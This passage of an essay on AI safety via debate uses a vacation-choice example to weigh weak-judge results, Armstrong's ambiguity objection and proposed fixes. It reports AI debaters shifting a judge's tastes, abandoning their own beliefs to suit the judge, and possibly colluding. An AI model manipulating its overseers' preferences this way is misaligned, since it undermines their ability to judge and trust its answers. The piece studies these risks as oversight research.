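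Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, with the stronger model debating and the weaker one judging. Compared with consultancy, debate made the judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones in three pairs and had no effect in two. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims without checking them. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, one of these judges had verified the answer in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

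The traveller in the dialogue doesn't check anything either. They believe Alice about the passport and then Bob about the expedited service, although they could settle both points on the passport office's website. A traveller who checked would be less easily swayed by each new argument.

Elasky and colleagues also found that rebuttals made almost no difference. In the successful pairs, the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether it read the full debate or only the opening statements. But their critic could examine the proposed answer before making its opening statement, whereas Bob's opening is a single word and the real arguments come later. They also tested only finished models, so rebuttals might still be useful in training. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, letting Alice reply to Bob's criticism helped the weakened judge, raising its accuracy nearly to that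 of the normal judge without a reply. The reply did not help the normal judge.

The weakest judges may do better if the advisers do not compete. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement together, step by step, instead of debating. This raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average compared with debate, but stronger judges did about 3% worse. Alice and Bob could settle the passport question this way before the traveller heard about it. The traveller would then have to trust that they had not agreed on something false. Irving and colleagues made debate zero-sum because of this risk of collusion.

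Even an honest debater who knows the answer may not be able to convince the judge. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train Bob on a fixed set of Alice's solutions. Bob learned to classify the solutions accurately when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They attributed the slow improvement to a judge that was either too hard to persuade or too inconsistent to learn from.

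## A question with too many right answers

The 2018 dialogue has an unstated premise that warmer is better. Some people would rather see glaciers, and others have no settled preference until someone describes both places to them. For these people, a debate could end with either destination even if every factual claim in it were true.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong made this objection in *Problems with AI debate* (dated 26 August 2019 on LessWrong's index page *Debate (AI safety technique)*). Armstrong thought debate worked well when people could check the answer, perhaps with a hint from the AI. For example, an AI that predicts a rocket won't reach space can tell the engineers to test how well the seals hold in extreme cold. He doubted that debate could handle questions whose meaning is unclear, and gave the vacation as one example.

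Armstrong's Alice knows that she would lose the argument about the passport, so she promotes Alaska's untamed wilderness, new landscapes and the comfort of a familiar language. Bob promotes Bali's ancient civilisation, new social experiences and the chance to learn a language. What the traveller wants depends on which of these things they are thinking about, and that depends on how the debaters present them and in what order. The traveller decides that they have always been an explorer if Alice does better, or a student of history if Bob does. They would sincerely endorse either result, which is what Armstrong meant by a question with too many right answers.

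A small calculation shows when this can happen. Suppose the traveller cares only about wilderness and history. They give Alaska 9 out of 10 for wilderness and 3 for history, and they give Bali 4 and 9. If w is the share of their attention that goes to wilderness, the totals are

Alaska = 9w + 3(1 − w)

Bali = 4w + 9(1 − w)

The two scores are equal when w is 6/11, or about 0.55. At 0.6 Alaska wins by 6.6 to 6.0, and at 0.5 Bali wins by 6.5 to 6.0. Bob only has to make history slightly more prominent to change the winner, even though neither debater disputes any of the scores. But if w is 0.9, Alaska leads by 8.4 to 4.5, and promoting Bali is unlikely to close that gap. So the objection applies to travellers whose priorities are both close to the balance point and easy to shift.

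The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie doesn't help those travellers, because nobody has lied. The two-move argument also fails, because it requires a judge who can rank any two places, and this judge's ranking depends on how the debaters present them.

If the traveller would enjoy either trip, the choice between them might not matter much. Armstrong was more concerned about what the debaters learn. Training rewards them for changing what the judge cares about, and they would do the same when asked what a good future looks like. Using the trained system poses another problem, because it may give only its opening answer. It might recommend Bali because a debate would have made the traveller interested in history, even though this traveller never heard the debate.

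### One pixel, two verdicts

Armstrong's other example adapts the game in which two players describe a hidden photograph. The animal in the photograph is genetically a cat but looks and behaves like a dog. A caption reads "The owner identifies it as a dog."

In one version, Alice gets the judge to accept that genes determine whether an animal is a cat. She argues that nobody would write such a caption about an ordinary dog. Bob claims that the caption says "cat", and they argue over a single letter until Alice reveals a pixel proving that it is an "o", so the judge decides that the animal is a cat. In the other version, Bob first gets the judge to accept that a dog is whatever looks like a dog and fills a dog's role in human life. He cites the same caption, Alice misquotes it, and he reveals the same pixel, so the judge decides that the animal is a dog.

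In both versions the debate correctly catches the lie about the caption. But what the caption proves depends on a definition chosen beforehand, and no pixel can show which definition is right. Likewise, in the vacation example, Bob can prove that the passport will arrive in time, but this matters only to someone who wants to go to Bali.

### Pleading that the places cannot be compared

As a partial answer to this problem, Irving and colleagues wanted the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. In their example, Alice says the vacation question is hard to answer with confidence because Alaska and Bali are too dissimilar to compare. Bob must then find an advantage of Bali that Alice cannot match with an equally important but incomparable advantage of Alaska. Temples may not be enough, because Alice can reply with glaciers and the judge may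 have no way to weigh one against the other. A warm sea might be enough if the traveller mainly wants to swim.

Alice has to argue for her plea because otherwise she could make it on every question, and debate would be useless. Irving and colleagues use a long board game to illustrate how to test such a plea. Alice says the game will take more than 100 moves to settle. The debaters then play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, her plea was unjustified.

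The vacation question has no such test. Only the judge can say whether temples and glaciers are comparable, and both debaters are trying to influence the judge. Armstrong replied that if Alice expects Bali to win, she will stress the question's ambiguity, and Bob will insist that it is clear. Most questions are somewhat ambiguous, so either of them might succeed. Armstrong called this the "Ministry of Ambiguity versus the Department of Clarity" and concluded that the plea only gives the debaters another point on which to manipulate the judge.

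The rejoinder is convincing if the debaters can only argue. But whether a traveller's choice depends on the presentation can be tested. Irving and colleagues suggest holding each debate twice, with the order swapped, to correct for any advantage in speaking first or second. The same method could test Alice's plea that the question is ambiguous. If the winner changes with the order, she has good evidence for it. A person would remember the first debate while judging the second, so the test could use a model trained to predict that person's verdicts, which can judge each debate without having seen the other.

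If Bali won 70 of 100 simulated debates, Bob could still call the preference clear and Alice could call it ambiguous. But they would be arguing about what a known number means, which leaves less room for manipulation than Armstrong feared.

Irving and colleagues point out that people would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance too often, but might not notice if they did so too rarely. If Alice and Bob both expect to win by promoting their destinations, neither has a reason to mention the ambiguity, and the traveller gets a confident recommendation.

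### Punishing the sales pitch

The 2018 paper "AI safety via debate" also suggests telling the judge to punish misleading behaviour once the other debater has exposed it, even if the original question then goes unanswered. The hope is that good debaters will convince the judge by finding subtle arguments, not through "misleading salesmanship". Suppose Alice says that Alaska is pleasantly warm, and Bob points out that this is true only in summer and that it is February. Bob should win, even if this traveller would love Alaska in the snow.

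Armstrong's point about ambiguity doesn't affect this rule, but the rule has a different weakness. Alice can argue for Alaska without misleading anyone, because the wilderness is vast and people there do speak English. Bob could object that she has picked the facts that suit her, but he has done the same for Bali.

The rule is more useful if the debaters know something about the traveller. In the 2018 proposal, a question can come with background material, such as "Should we interview Eve?" accompanied by Eve's résumé and links to her past work. The vacation question could come with a list of the traveller's last ten trips. If eight were to old cities and Alice says that the traveller has always been an explorer, Bob can use the list to show that her flattery is false.

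Such a list would also make the question less ambiguous, because it shows what this person usually enjoys. Some ambiguity would remain, because someone who has visited eight old cities may be tired of them, and Alice would be right to raise that possibility.

### Could the traveller be convinced of either?

One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested a different answer to the vacation question: "You could be convinced that either Alaska or Bali is a good vacation destination." This is true for the traveller in the calculation, and it is more informative than admitting ignorance. But the commenter was not sure it could win a debate. The judge has to hear one case first, and if it convinces them, they would deny that the other case could have convinced them.

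The commenter thought this answer would do better under factored evaluation, a method related to amplification that splits a judgement into parts and examines them separately. One branch would cover the strongest case for Alaska and another the strongest case for Bali. If both cases were convincing on their own, the answer would be correct.

This avoids the problem of order only if the person examining Bali has not already heard about Alaska. Using different people for each destination is one way to ensure that. If 40 of 50 travellers who heard only Alice's case chose Alaska, and 40 of another 50 who heard only Bob's chose Bali, then travellers in general could clearly be persuaded to choose either place. A particular traveller might still have a firm preference, and a traveller without one would still have to choose.

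The same commenter suggested a third AI that predicts which case will convince the judge, given which one the judge hears first. It reports its probabilities only to someone outside the debate, so that the predictions cannot influence the result. After many debates, people can check whether the predictions are calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time. They can also check for discrimination, meaning that the AI gives higher probabilities to outcomes that occur than to those that don't. An AI that gave Bali 50% every time might be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone predict the judge's choice.

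This proposal is the most practical of the replies because it makes Armstrong's worry measurable. Suppose the AI predicts an 80% chance that the traveller will choose Bali if Bob speaks first and a 30% chance if Alice does. The gap of 50 percentage points estimates how much the order matters. Each traveller hears only one order, but if a coin toss decides which, researchers can check both predictions against the choices of many travellers. However, a model that predicts what will persuade someone would be very useful to Alice and Bob, so it would have to stay out of their reach, and even then it would only detect ambiguity without resolving it.

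Another reply questioned whether the vacation question is as ambiguous as it looks. The commenter suggested that there may be an objective theory of fun, which Bob could explain and use to show that Bali is the better choice. Similarly, someone might argue that a curved shape such as a circle has no well-defined area, and another person could respond by explaining integration, the mathematical method for calculating it.

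But integration is convincing partly because it agrees with what everyone already accepts about rectangles. A theory of fun has much less agreement to start from. Most people would agree that one place is better than another if it is better in every respect, but this doesn't help when one has glaciers and the other has temples. Irving and colleagues saw a similar difficulty with sophisticated arguments in general, since a debater who relies on an unfamiliar way of reasoning must first convince the judge that it is sound, which may be impossible.

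The commenter accepted that even with such a theory, some questions would remain ambiguous and the debaters would still have reasons to manipulate the judge. In the same reply, the commenter called it "extremely dangerous" to let AI systems routinely teach people how to think about a question. That seems more dangerous than being misled by a brochure about one trip, because a traveller who accepts a false theory of fun may apply it to many other choices.

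### Debates on subjective questions

The group that tested human judges in 2026 had earlier held debates on questions with no agreed answer, reported in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025). They began with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked four language models each question several times and in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which every model gave consistent answers, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs.

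The researchers then asked a model which side it would like to defend. They described a judge whose character clashed with the model's own belief, such as a vindictive judge for a model that had put duty above retribution. Each debater spoke three times, for up to about 200 words. The two spoke simultaneously in some debates and took turns in others. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner.

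When the debaters spoke simultaneously, each argued both sides of every question, so no model had the easier side more often. The table shows how often the model on the left won.

| Debater | Against GPT-4o | Against Claude Sonnet 4 | Against Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 69% | 61% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | – | 63% |
| GPT-4o | – | 44% | 56% |

These differences support part of Armstrong's objection, because the verdict depended on who was arguing. But the judge was also quite consistent. It judged each of the 12 simultaneous debates on a question twice, with the order of the arguments swapped, and on average it chose the same side in 84.5% of these 24 verdicts. Carro and colleagues took this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs played a large part in its decisions.

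Their choice of questions probably makes the judge look more stable than it would be on the Alaska-versus-Bali question. They discarded any question on which rewording changed a model's answer, so they might well have discarded a close choice between two vacations. Some of the dilemmas they used are also easy, such as whether to joke about the height of a shopper who can't reach the top shelf.

The study found that the models often abandoned their own beliefs to defend the side that seemed to suit the judge, but rarely did so when they had no description of the judge. This is a bad sign for moral questions, since what is right shouldn't depend on who is judging, but a traveller judging a debate about vacations partly wants an answer that suits them. If the traveller loves wilderness, Alice should recommend Alaska, whatever she would choose herself. Armstrong's worry applies if she instead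 tries to change the traveller's tastes.

Speaking second was also an advantage. Each pair of models held 290 turn-taking debates, and in five of the six pairs the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain. The second speaker can answer the opponent's latest argument and has the last word, as Bob does in the vacation dialogue. Besides simultaneous statements, Irving and colleagues suggest a handicap like the one in Go, where the player who moves second gets 6.5 extra points. In these debates the first speaker would need the bonus, and the judge would have to give scores instead of just naming a winner.

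The models were also more persuasive when they defended what they believed. Carro and colleagues saw this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Another possible explanation is that the judge, which is also a language model, shared many of the debaters' beliefs and so already favoured the side they believed in.

The last finding makes the third harder to interpret, because the better-written argument was not always on the winning side. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing what their author believed, it rated those that went against the author's beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported.

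These results are weak evidence about travellers, because the judge had no vacation to take and no tastes of its own to discover. It can try to be impartial on a moral question, but the right answer about a vacation depends on the traveller's own preferences. The researchers also told the judge to be objective and not to play the character they had described to the debaters. The experiment therefore shows that debaters try to suit their audience, but not whether this works. It is better evidence about the effect of speaking order, because measuring that effect requires no assumptions about the judge's tastes.

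### How far AI can move people

There is direct evidence that AI systems can change what people think. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed British policy questions with either an AI or a human persuader. The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for elite competitive debaters. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI.

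The AI systems' advantage came largely from the number of claims they made, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and were only as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false. This favours the short statements in the 2018 design, which would stop Alice from overwhelming the traveller with attractions.

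Bob's presence should help too, because he wins by exposing Alice's false claims, and the persuaders in this study had no opponent to expose theirs. But he can do little about true claims that she has chosen for their effect, and the study doesn't show what happens when two equally persuasive systems argue against each other.

Hackenburg and colleagues also contacted the participants again, typically ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Policy opinions and vacation preferences may not fade in the same way, but the result is a reason to doubt a preference that first appears during a debate. A traveller who booked Bali a year ahead might prefer Alaska again by the time of the trip.
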